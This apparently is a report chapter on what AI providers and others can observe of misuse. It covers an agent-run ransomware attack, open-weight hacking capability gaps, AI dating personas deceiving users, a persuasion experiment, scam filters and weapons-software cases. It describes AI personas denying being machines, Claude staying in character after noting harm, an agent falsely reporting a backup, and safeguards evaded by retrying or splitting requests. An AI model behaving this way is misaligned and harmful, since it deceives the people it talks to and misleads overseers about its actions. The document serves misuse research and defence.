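Criminals used an agent for actual extortion in 2026. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a ransomware operation that the cloud security company Sysdig considers the first documented one run from start to finish by a language model. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which gave the operator the name JADEPUFFER.

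The agent entered through an internet-facing server that ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It collected passwords and keys there, then moved to its real target, a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases. It never saved the encryption key or sent it anywhere, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address in the note is a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, and the model may have reproduced it from its training data. The address is also a live wallet, and Clark could not tell whether the operator controls it.

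Clark infers that a model was in charge partly from the speed of the attack. Thirty-one seconds after one failed login, the attacker sent a 15-line correction that fixed the cause. The commands contained comments explaining why the agent chose each target, which people seldom write in code they intend to use once. The agent also acted on text that someone had planted for it to read, which an ordinary scanning program would not have understood.

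Clark does not name the model, and he writes that Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or configuration. The security firm ZeroFox says the agent ran on stolen or rented access to commercial models, but Clark mentions stolen access only as a possibility. The agent did search the Langflow server for keys to OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini services, but that does not show which model it was running on. If it used a commercial model, the provider's logs may contain the whole attack, possibly under the name of a customer whose key the operator had stolen. If it used an open-weight model on the operator's own machines, no provider has such a record. The victim could see the same commands in either case.

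Sysdig still captured more than 600 distinct commands, with their times, the comments inside them and the internet addresses behind the attack. A provider would have had much the same record, plus the operator's instructions to the agent. The comments need checking, like anything an agent writes about itself. In one, the agent claimed to have copied the databases to another server before deleting them, but Clark found no evidence that it had copied them.

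The planted text, and a reference to a "jail" in which the agent saved a file, suggest that the Langflow server was a honeypot, a decoy that researchers leave exposed to record what attackers do, though Clark does not call it one. A honeypot would avoid many of the false alarms that Snowflake had when it monitored its own staff's agents, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy and almost everything that happens on it is suspicious. But it records only the attackers who happen to find it.

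Publishing the evidence did not stop the operator. Less than three weeks after the first report, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) described the operator's return to the same Langflow server, using one internet address and the ransom payment e-mail address from that report. The operator now had a compiled program, ENCFORGE, that encrypts about 180 types of file, including those that hold trained AI models. To get ENCFORGE onto the host computer from the isolated environment the agent had entered, the agent rewrote its script six times in under five and a half minutes. ENCFORGE cannot communicate over a network, so once it is running it needs neither the agent nor a provider. The operator therefore needed the model only to deliver the program, not at every step as in the first attack.

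### How long a provider's advantage lasts

Providers can watch only the abilities that attackers can't get from an open-weight model. AISI estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed models at hacking. It compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models, which users can reach only through an interface that the developer controls.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, ranging from problems a data analyst could solve to problems for experts with ten years' experience. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. In the example AISI describes in detail, the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

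AISI concluded that the open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the gap on its index of general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. For hacking alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a gap of six to seven months.

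| Test | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, simulated 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| AISI, simulated 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, general index | The best at each time | 4 on average |

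AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at hacking. This implies a gap of more than seven months, wider than the gap on shorter, less realistic tests. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

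The gap may be wider than these tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If that applied to Epoch's general figure of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. However, the post adds that some companies that host open-weight models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

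Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability on 1 January. If AISI's estimate holds, an open-weight model will match it between 1 May and 1 August. If the provider needs three months to learn how criminals use the ability and build a reliable filter, the filter protects people for one to four months before attackers can switch to the open-weight model.

However strict a provider's identity checks are, a ban delays an attacker only until he sets up an open-weight model as good as the provider's.

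The espionage group that used Claude may already be able to switch to a model it runs itself. GLM-5.2, which anyone could download by June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Anthropic detected the group's campaign in September 2025, two months before Opus 4.5 came out, so it could only have used older Claude models. The group would still have to adapt its software to the new model and find the hardware to run it.

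Cost and the models' own safeguards are only minor obstacles. One run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by retrying a few times. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions.

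Attackers may have stayed on commercial services until now because the best closed models were better and a hosted model is easier to use than one run on their own server. In the year ending March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking. Those attackers used Claude even though open-weight models were available throughout the year, but GLM-5.2 had not yet come out. The software company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for hacking-related work close to the level of the best closed models.

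AISI warns against extending its figures to other abilities. Epoch's results support this, since its gap is wider for hacking than for general ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks, and that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. But answering questions about biology is very different from doing the laboratory work.

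The estimate also can't predict the next model. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI doesn't claim that open-weight models will match them on the same schedule. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer planned to release its weights later that month (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

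AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare, because they can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same ability without safeguards. This helps only defenders who make the repairs. JADEPUFFER's operator entered through a flaw that the US government had listed in May 2025 as actively exploited, then used a weakness from 2021 and a default password key that had been public since 2020.

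### Who else can see the act

Defenders can still detect an attack when it reaches its target, whatever model it comes from. Sysdig recorded JADEPUFFER without knowing which model was behind it, and Hugging Face removed OpenAI's agents a week before OpenAI recognised them as its own. Security firms can sometimes find an attacker's preparations too. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes how alerts from one odd computer in a customer's network led Sophos to a collection of malicious software that an attacker had used AI to develop and test. Sophos linked the collection to ransomware and data theft.

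When an attack has many targets, at least one of them is especially likely to notice it. If each of 30 targets has only a one-in-ten chance of spotting the agent, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 96 per cent (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.958). But a target can block the attack only on itself. The others benefit only if it publishes what it found and they act on it, whereas a provider's ban interrupts the attack on every target at once.

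Companies that rent out servers come closest to the provider's position. In the second JADEPUFFER operation, the agent tried to download ENCFORGE from a server on Google Cloud. The download failed, but researchers retrieved the program from the server. Google could shut down that server without knowing anything about the model, but the attacker could rent another elsewhere. A company that rents out graphics processors may host the model itself, as could have happened with the Russian drone team's training work, but it normally sees who pays and how hard the machines are working, not what the customer is computing.

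Some open-weight models do run behind a provider, because people who don't want to buy the hardware can pay a hosting company to run them. That company receives every prompt and command, as Anthropic does with Claude, and could apply filters and ban accounts. The LessWrong post mentions that people who test models privately may choose hosts with zero data retention to protect their material. A criminal could do the same, and would have many more hosts to choose from than for a closed model.

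## A dating-app fraud run by AI personas

Fraud is a harder test than hacking of the third condition, that someone can recognise the harm in the provider's record. A hacker's agent leaves commands there, such as a network scan or an attempt to copy a database, while a fraudster's agent may leave only friendly conversation. In September 2026 Anthropic described a China-based app studio, in a case it labels GTG-15001, that had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human.

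Anthropic found that more than 4,700 Claude personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. They exchanged about 2.36 million messages, nearly 170,000 a day. Even if users wrote half of them, writing the rest by hand would have taken the studio about 175 people, each typing a message a minute for eight hours every day.

### How the apps made money

Users, mainly in the United States, swiped through a feed in which about three profiles in four were Claude personas and the rest were real people, with no way to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up a quota, and users bought coins to refill it. A construction worker from Texas interviewed in CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* paid US$10 for 500 coins, enough for about ten minutes of texting, and then took out a US$40 monthly subscription. The app blocked messages that mentioned Instagram or TikTok, which kept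 the conversation where the studio could charge for it.

The studio instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead each user through a fixed sequence of stages of conversation. Other parts of its software generated fake likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

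The studio hired people to make live video calls and follow users back on social media, which Claude could not do. It recruited them by invitation and paid them for each message, call and follow. Max Aurel, a logistics worker from Chicago, told CNA that a woman called him by video less than a minute after he joined the app Romi. The call cut off after two minutes, and the app asked him to buy credits to continue. He was sure she was real and thought the first video call was what hooked people. CNA could not verify which of the users' contacts were human.

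Some of the calls were less convincing. The security researcher Matthew Gore-Kormanik received one that showed only a moving curtain, according to NDTV's *Dating App Scams Use Gig Workers, AI Chatbots To Deceive Thousands*. The match later complimented his voice, although his microphone had been off.

AI also wrote some of the hired workers' messages. A small model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one, which replaced the reply Claude would have sent. Anthropic's records therefore lacked both the video calls and the workers' messages, the parts of the service that made the apps look genuine. According to CNA, OpenAI acted in February against a fake dating agency in Cambodia that also used both a chatbot and human staff, in its case to attract young men in Indonesia.

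### Why the conversations looked harmless

Anthropic writes that the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that no exchange revealed the deception or the charges. Customers of an honest companion app know they are talking to a machine, so a flirtatious message there is harmless. The same message is fraudulent on Romi because of what the studio told its users outside the conversation.

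More messages do not solve this problem. In the earlier example of a hacker's agent, each request was 1.05 times as likely to come from an intruder as from an honest customer, so 200 requests were enough to make the provider almost certain it was dealing with an intruder. If a persona's message is equally likely to come from an honest app and a fraudulent one, that ratio is 1, and the provider is no more certain after reading all 2.36 million messages than before.

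The record did contain some weak evidence of fraud, such as the rule forbidding characters from disclosing that they were automated. An honest companion app has less need for that rule, although some users want a character that never breaks the illusion. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning, like those OpenAI now requires on its tests, might have flagged these exchanges. Anthropic does not mention having one on this traffic.

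### What gave the network away

Anthropic found the network after noticing that one account was sending an unusually large number of requests a day, according to NDTV. The other signs also came from the accounts rather than the conversations. The studio got access through Chinese resellers, spread its work over many throwaway organisations, and sent its traffic through a US proxy server. Its employees held some of the accounts directly. Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often disrupt accounts from such reseller networks.

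A provider can count requests and compare internet addresses without storing anyone's conversations, so these signs would remain available under a zero data retention contract. But the provider cannot use them to tell a fraud from a busy, honest customer, and they become harder to see when the studio splits its traffic among more accounts.

The clearest evidence of dishonesty was in the studio's developer documentation. It described a component that ran only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app, code that used different names in each app so that the stores would not link the apps, and a redirect to outside payment companies that the studio could hide during a review. Anthropic does not explain where it found the documentation, but the studio had used Claude to build the apps as well as to run the personas. If the documentation came from that work, the deception was visible in the studio's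 programming sessions but not in its millions of chat messages.

An outsider also connected the apps without seeing Anthropic's records. Digital Trends' *Looking for love?* reports that Gore-Kormanik found shared code and servers behind several supposedly separate apps. Apple and Google held copies of the apps and could have looked for the same links. Several apps stayed in the stores for months after Anthropic discovered the network, and one, Kira, was still on Google Play on 17 September. Anthropic shared its evidence with both companies but does not say when.

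Banning the accounts stopped every persona that ran on them, as the claim about agents predicts. Anthropic does not say when it banned the accounts or how long the studio had operated before April. It shared its findings with other AI companies, since the studio could give the same instructions to another model. Chatting also requires a less capable model than hacking does, so an open-weight model might be good enough, and no provider could then ban the studio.

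### Scammers who use AI to draft

A human scammer can ask a model for the same messages and send them himself. Anthropic (2025) described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that offered romance scammers a choice of AI models and had more than 10,000 users a month. Its advertising recommended Claude for emotionally intelligent replies. The bot helped scammers write to people in the United States, Japan and Korea whose languages they did not speak well. Anthropic followed a lead from an independent researcher. The bot's requests to Claude may not have shown that it was used for scams, but its advertising said so openly.

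Drafting of this kind is advisory use, but the provider may see nearly as much of it as it sees of an automated persona. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) investigates romance-baiting, a scam in which the scammer builds a romance or friendship over weeks or months and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment platform. Crime syndicates run these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of human trafficking. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five people who had lost money.

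All 34 insiders asked about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's latest messages, or the whole chat, and asked for a reply. They also used ChatGPT to translate and to polish their tone. OpenAI therefore received both sides of many conversations, but did not see workers send the messages. Because managers feared surveillance by the Chinese government, they told workers to avoid Chinese models. The syndicates evidently thought a model provider could hold evidence against them, and preferred an American provider.

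A scammer who asks AI for a warm reply to a lonely person is hard to detect because honest people make very similar requests. *AI is writing your date’s messages*, in The Next Web, reports that 26 per cent of US adults, or tens of millions of people, have used AI for dating help. The most common use is drafting messages to matches and interpreting the replies, according to *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn’s Modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press story in Deccan Chronicle.

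A ban by an AI provider does more damage to a studio that runs AI personas than to a scammer who drafts messages with AI, because the personas cannot write anything without a model. The scammer still has his scripts, his photographs and his victim's phone number, and can write the next message himself, though perhaps not in languages he doesn't know, such as Portuguese or Arabic.

### Can an AI win a victim's trust?

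Gressel and colleagues studied whether an AI could take over all the chatting. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on first contact and trust-building, which are mostly scripted. Senior staff then took over to get the money. The researchers heard of no syndicate that had automated the whole process, and insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than an AI model.

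The researchers then ran an experiment on WhatsApp:

1. They recruited 32 volunteers through a university community and its networks, of whom 22 finished.
2. Each volunteer chatted for seven days with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent. The volunteers believed that both were human.
3. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and management. It delayed its answers, added typing errors and went offline at night.
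4. Both partners followed an agenda that the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks, without any romance.
5. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

The AI persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 per cent (about four). Volunteers also trusted the AI more on a combined questionnaire score (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. One volunteer asked the persona whether he was using AI to answer her, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

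The gap between 46 and 18 per cent is uncertain because, with only 22 volunteers, a few different decisions would change it considerably. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers under threat of violence. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app on a different pretext, which may explain some of the gap. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing savings. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that an AI can pass as a person for a week with people who are not watching for an AI.

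Nothing in the models prevented this. The researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five direct questions, such as whether the partner was an AI, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed the truth, because the instructions told the model to pose as a person. Gressel and colleagues want providers to enforce disclosure. This would help a suspicious user who asks, but only if the question reaches the model. A studio like the one behind Romi controls the app between the user and Claude, so it could intercept the question and reply with a stock denial.

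### How filters did on the conversations

Gressel and colleagues also tested three filters that developers can add to their products. They could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 seven-day romance-baiting conversations, which covered first contact and trust-building but not the request for money. Experts on these scams reviewed 40 per cent of these conversations. For comparison, the researchers generated two other kinds of scam and some ordinary chats. A conversation counted as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

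| Conversations (250 of each kind) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scam in online selling | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The 18.8 per cent figure for OpenAI's filter is too high. The researchers read the romance-baiting conversations that the filters had flagged and found that every flag was a mistake. In one conversation, the filter had classed an affectionate joke as harassment. The researchers therefore put the true detection rate at zero for all three filters.

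Meta's filter did well on tax scams because those conversations contain threats and urgent demands. The filters from OpenAI and Google look mainly for abusive language, so it is unsurprising that they missed fraud, friendly or not. The test also gives little evidence of what a provider could find by comparing whole accounts, which is how Anthropic noticed the dating network. The researchers recommend software that follows a conversation over time and looks for a sudden romance followed by talk of money. But if a senior scammer takes over before the talk of money begins, the provider's record may end too early to show this pattern.

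### Who sees the payment

None of the 25,000 users paid through Claude. When someone buys coins inside an app, the app store usually handles the payment, so it knows the buyer's account, the amount and the developer. If the user pays by card on another page, a payment processor takes the card details for the seller. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, passes the request to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it.

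These companies see the payment whether a person or an AI wrote the messages that led to it. CNA reports that in July 2025 a court in the Chinese city of Xingyang jailed a chat worker who had used a false name, age and marital status on a dating app. One man had spent 39,327 yuan (about US$5,500) on the app. His payments would have looked the same if an AI persona had deceived him.

The studio's redirect took some payments away from Apple and Google, and would have left the processor, the card network and the bank to notice the fraud. This is difficult because a deceived customer uses his own card and wants the coins, so his payment looks genuine. If 2,500 of the 25,000 users each spent US$40, the studio would take US$100,000, but no bank would see any customer lose more than US$40. The card network could see 2,500 payments to one seller, as it would for a popular game. Disputed payments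 might alert it, but people who never learn that their match was a machine have no reason to dispute them.

Charging for conversation is not fraud in itself. Ma Rui, a technology analyst, told CNA that the apps mainly encouraged people to keep chatting, which she distinguished from schemes that take someone's retirement savings. Brian Hanley of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance was more troubled that the deception appeared to be built into the product. The two users CNA interviewed lost no more than the price of a subscription. Recognising the fraud required knowing both that the matches were machines and that the advertising called them human. Anthropic knew the matches were machines, but the payment companies had no access to that information.

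Banks have better evidence in romance-baiting, where losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The victim makes repeated, growing payments, and a bank that knows the customer's usual spending can question or delay them. To head off the victim's doubts, the scammers show early profits and often allow small withdrawals. Once the money is in cryptocurrency, the bank can no longer stop it. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals have laundered more than US$75 billion through accounts linked to scams in four years, and that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05 per cent of them.

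### When an agent holds the card

The provider sees more when its model makes the payment. If a user gives an agent a card and asks it to buy a train ticket, the order is a tool call, so the provider can block it. It could not block a coin purchase when a person on Romi tapped the button. The bank sees the same card payment in either case, and may not know that an agent made it.

| | A deceived person buys coins | An agent buys with a stored card |
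|---|---|---|
| AI provider | The chat, but no payment | The user's request, the order and the shop's reply |
| Shop or app | The purchase and the customer's account | The purchase, and possibly signs of automation |
| App store | The purchase, unless the app redirects it | Usually nothing, unless the agent buys inside an app |
| Card network and bank | Card, seller, amount and time | Card, seller, amount and time |
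| Who can stop the payment | App store, processor, network or bank | The same companies, and the AI provider |

The provider loses this advantage if the agent only writes the software. Anthropic described a Spanish-speaking criminal who used Claude Code to maintain a shop for stolen credit cards. His software switched between three services that check whether a card still works, and sent the cards in batches with deliberate delays, which could help hide the checks from the companies that received them. Anthropic could still see the code, but it would not have seen the finished program checking cards.

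### How Visa identifies an agent

Shops have a problem of their own with agents, since many already block automated visitors. An agent on a shop's website might be collecting prices, testing stolen cards or buying for a real customer, and Visa's *From bot to buyer* argues that the shop needs to know which. Visa announced its answer, the Trusted Agent Protocol, on 14 October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Introduces ‘Trusted Agent Protocol’ for AI Shopping*. It works as follows:

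1. Visa vets the agent and, if it approves, the agent receives its own signing key, as VentureBeat explains.
2. When the agent visits a shop's website, it uses the key to add a digital signature to its request. Only the holder of the key can produce this signature, but anyone with a matching public key can check it.
3. The request contains the agent's intent, such as buying a particular product, and data showing whether the customer has an account with the shop. Fintech News Singapore adds that it may also include payment information.
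4. The shop reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks the signature against it, according to Visa's specification. If somebody has altered the signed part, the check fails.

Visa's protocol is similar to the agent identifier that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024. The shop learns which approved agent sent the request, what the request is for and whether the agent is acting for a known customer. It does not learn what the customer said to the agent, or whether a scammer talked the customer into the purchase. Visa said at the launch that the first specifications apply to its own network. Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard and American Express are using Web Bot Auth, a standard for signing automated requests that Visa's protocol is aligned with.

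Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) keeps a fuller record of the customer's consent. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes signed records, called mandates, that accompany each transaction. If the customer is present, one mandate records what he asked for and another records his approval of the final basket. These records are meant to serve as evidence in disputes. AP2's first version covered purchases with the customer present, and its newer documentation adds purchases an agent makes alone. If an agent bought the wrong thing, or an attacker took control of it, the mandates could help show that the customer never agreed to the purchase. But a scam victim's mandate would be genuine, because the victim did agree.

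Neither scheme would have exposed the dating apps, because their personas bought nothing. Visa's protocol also protects sellers from dishonest buyers, and on Romi the seller was dishonest. A thief can avoid the protocol by having his agent use an ordinary web browser without a signature. Shops could become stricter with unsigned agents as signed ones become common, but they would still have to let human customers in, and the thief's agent would try to pass as one.

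### Who is better placed to stop financial fraud

In finance, the payment system has most of the advantage in seeing and stopping harm. A bank can stop a payment whether the scammer wrote his own messages, copied them from ChatGPT or had a model on his own computer run the conversation. An AI provider can act only on what its own model does, and it has a record of the payment only when its model places the order. Shops also receive the signatures that identify agents in payments, so the new evidence about agents is accumulating mainly outside the AI companies.

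The provider can act before anyone has paid, and it can know that a customer's "match" is a machine, which a bank can't learn from a card payment. That knowledge is most useful to the companies that handle the money. Anthropic says it shared its evidence on the dating network with Apple, Google and other AI companies. It names no bank, card network or payment processor, though these could have cut off the studio's income whichever model it used next.

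## A rocket cell in Yemen that used Claude as its engineers

Making a guided rocket takes programming as well as workshop labour, and an AI provider can see only the programming. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a cell in northern Yemen, labelled GTG-87001, that used Claude to write guidance and control software, which steers a rocket and keeps it stable in flight. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a long-range ballistic missile and a missile family with several variants. It test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed.

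The cell's members used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research, and a third to review the first one's code.

The case falls between agentic and advisory use. Claude acted as an agent on the software, writing the code and running flight simulations, but people built and fired the rocket. Outlook Business' *Missile Development Meets Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not claim that Claude launched or controlled the rocket.

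The Yemeni cell had a reason to come back to Claude, because a rocket that fails its test needs more engineering, whereas finished spyware like the Iranian operator's can keep working on its own.

### What Anthropic could see

Within hours of the firing, the members asked Claude why the test had failed, which is how Anthropic knows about the failure, AP reports. Someone taking advice need not report the outcome, but these users wanted an explanation of the failure, so they had to tell Claude about it.

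| Stage | What reached Anthropic | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the software | Requests, code and reviews | The aims that the members concealed |
| Simulated flights | Commands and results, when Claude ran them | Anything the members ran without Claude |
| Building the rocket | Only what the members chose to mention | The workshop, the parts and the suppliers |
| The test | Nothing at the time | The launch |
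| After the test | Questions about the failure | The flight itself, except through the members' account and data |
| After the ban | Nothing from the banned accounts | Any later work or launch |

Anthropic acknowledges that it had a limited view of the wider programme. It has no evidence that the cell put a working weapon into service, but it probably would not have any if the cell succeeded after the ban.

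Anthropic gives no dates for the cell's work, the test or the ban, but the order of events is clear. The members could use Claude hours after the launch, so at least one account was open when they fired the rocket. Anthropic acted after the project had moved from simulation to a live test, but before any harm that it knows of.

### How the cell got past the safeguards

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but some got through, and the company doesn't say how many. The members hid their goals and the products the software was for. They also split the work so that no single session showed what they intended.

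The disguise was plausible because civilian drones also need steering and stabilization software. Dividing the work among several copies of Claude would not have looked strange either, since honest programmers have one copy check another's code. A single request may not show whether the vehicle will carry a camera or a warhead.

The blocked requests could still have helped an investigator, because one plainly prohibited request gives a provider reason to re-examine the rest of the account's work, including code that had looked innocent. Anthropic says it identified the cell during internal investigations into suspected weapons development, but it doesn't say whether the blocked requests prompted those investigations. If they did, the filters were more useful for drawing attention to the account than for stopping the work.

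Anthropic has since launched classifiers intended to detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives. It hasn't said how often they block legitimate engineering work or whether they compare sessions, which they would probably need to do to stop a group like this one.

### What the ban delayed

Anthropic writes that it "disrupted" the weapons operations described in its report, meaning that it banned every account it could link to each group. It adds that this shut down the whole operation. In Yemen, that can be true only of the work done through Claude, because the cell had already built a set of simulation tools that runs offline and needs neither Claude nor the commercial engineering program MATLAB.

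Such tools let the members test changes to their software without firing a rocket, but someone still has to write the changes and work out what went wrong. The ban ended the cell's access to Claude, which had done that work. The cell kept its simulator, its hardware, what its members had learned and presumably the code Claude had already written.

How long the ban delayed the cell depends on how many corrections its software still needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each correction takes one week with Claude and three weeks without it. The ban then delays the cell by 20 weeks if ten corrections are left, and by two weeks if only one is left.

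Even that may overstate the delay. If the cell needs four weeks to build each new rocket and can correct the software in the meantime, a correction that takes three weeks is ready before the rocket is, and the ban causes no delay. Losing Claude slows a weapons programme only when the programme is waiting for software.

Getting hardware appears to be a bottleneck for the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen. They claim to make weapons domestically, but the Stimson Center, an American research institute, writes that domestic assembly needs imported components at every level. Navies and customs officers can watch for those imports whether or not the cell has a Claude account, though they don't always find much. On 27 March 2026, forces of Yemen's internationally recognised government stopped a ship from the Iranian port that supplies the Houthis, the third interception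 in under 20 days, and found copper wire and medicines.

The cell could also replace Claude with another model. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports how well several models do comparable work. Each model wrote software to fly a small simulated drone into a vehicle. After every launch, the model received the results and could revise its code before the next one, much as the Yemeni cell did after its failed test. Each model had 540 launches across nine levels of difficulty.

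| Model | Can anyone download it? | Hits at the easiest level | Hits at all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 80% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | 53% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 15% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 5% | 0.7% |

On this test, a group that moved to the open-weight Kimi K3 would lose a great deal if it had been using Opus 5, but nothing if it had been using Sonnet 5. Anthropic doesn't say which Claude model the cell used, and that model may have been older than any of these.

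The test also measures what a model can do without an engineer's help. According to Anthropic, the groups it caught developing weapons already had expertise in the hardware, so they could probably correct some of a weaker model's mistakes. A simulated drone is also a poor substitute for a rocket, and the company accepts that nothing replaces trials with real hardware. It expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

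### A Russian buyer whose requests looked ordinary

Filters blocked many of the rocket cell's suspicious requests. Anthropic had less evidence in the case it labels GTG-27006. A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers.

Claude found intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong that could supply European-made products. It drafted requests for quotations in English, Chinese and Russian, and wrote formal tender documents. Claude and software that operates a web browser collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender and merged the spreadsheets. One order was for German-made magnetic sensors, which the manager said were for civilian biomedical work. The business also had a contract to build a hospital for a unit of Russia's National Guard.

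Purchasing departments routinely send requests for prices like this one. Anthropic writes that this kind of activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane". To stop it, a filter would have to block an ordinary price request. The user would not need to disguise anything, because nothing in the request describes a weapon.

The manager was much more open with his director than with suppliers. Claude helped him write briefings in Russian that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, named the controls and explained how the goods would reach Russia through a third country. The e-mails to suppliers presented the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation. Anthropic received both the briefings and the e-mails, so its records contained something close to a confession among hundreds of dull documents. Anthropic doesn't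 explain how it found the account.

Nobody else was likely to see both halves of the scheme. A supplier in China would have seen the misleading e-mail and a delivery address in Russia. These might have made it suspicious, but the sale would not necessarily have broken any law that applied to the supplier. A German manufacturer might have seen only an order from a Chinese distributor. The provider therefore had the best view of the whole scheme, though it was badly placed to recognise any single step.

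The ban took away the manager's drafting assistant and automated back office, but he still had his suppliers, prices and contracts. He had also asked Claude to change the recipient on an order that he described as already shipped, and the ban could not stop that shipment. Customs officers or the carrier might have stopped it if somebody had told them in time. Anthropic says it banned the account and added monitoring to catch new ones. In describing this case, it doesn't mention passing the intermediaries' names to export-control authorities, though it says it generally shares such findings with public and private partners.

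### A new source of intelligence on weapons

Outside investigators have traced the Houthis' weapons through seized parts and smuggling routes. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* draws on more than 800 missile and drone parts that authorities seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, and finds evidence of a continuing supply from Iran. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* is based on about 150 interviews, port statistics, seizure records, and satellite images of suspected smuggling sites, including some that show how brightly the sites were lit at night.

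These methods are good at finding parts and the routes they travel. They would probably not have revealed that a small group was writing its own guidance software, what it hoped to build, how it divided the work or that one of its tests had failed. Anthropic learned all of this while the weapons were still in development, and shared information with public and private partners. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls weapons software a new category in Anthropic's reporting on misuse. The report describes six such cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

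In some of the other cases, the user's questions revealed a lot. In one, labelled GTG-17003, a Chinese user who described himself as a defence intelligence writer asked about foreign microwave weapons over dozens of sessions and had Claude draft briefings for senior leaders. His use was almost entirely advisory, and from it Anthropic could see what he wanted to know and which suppliers he was trying to identify.

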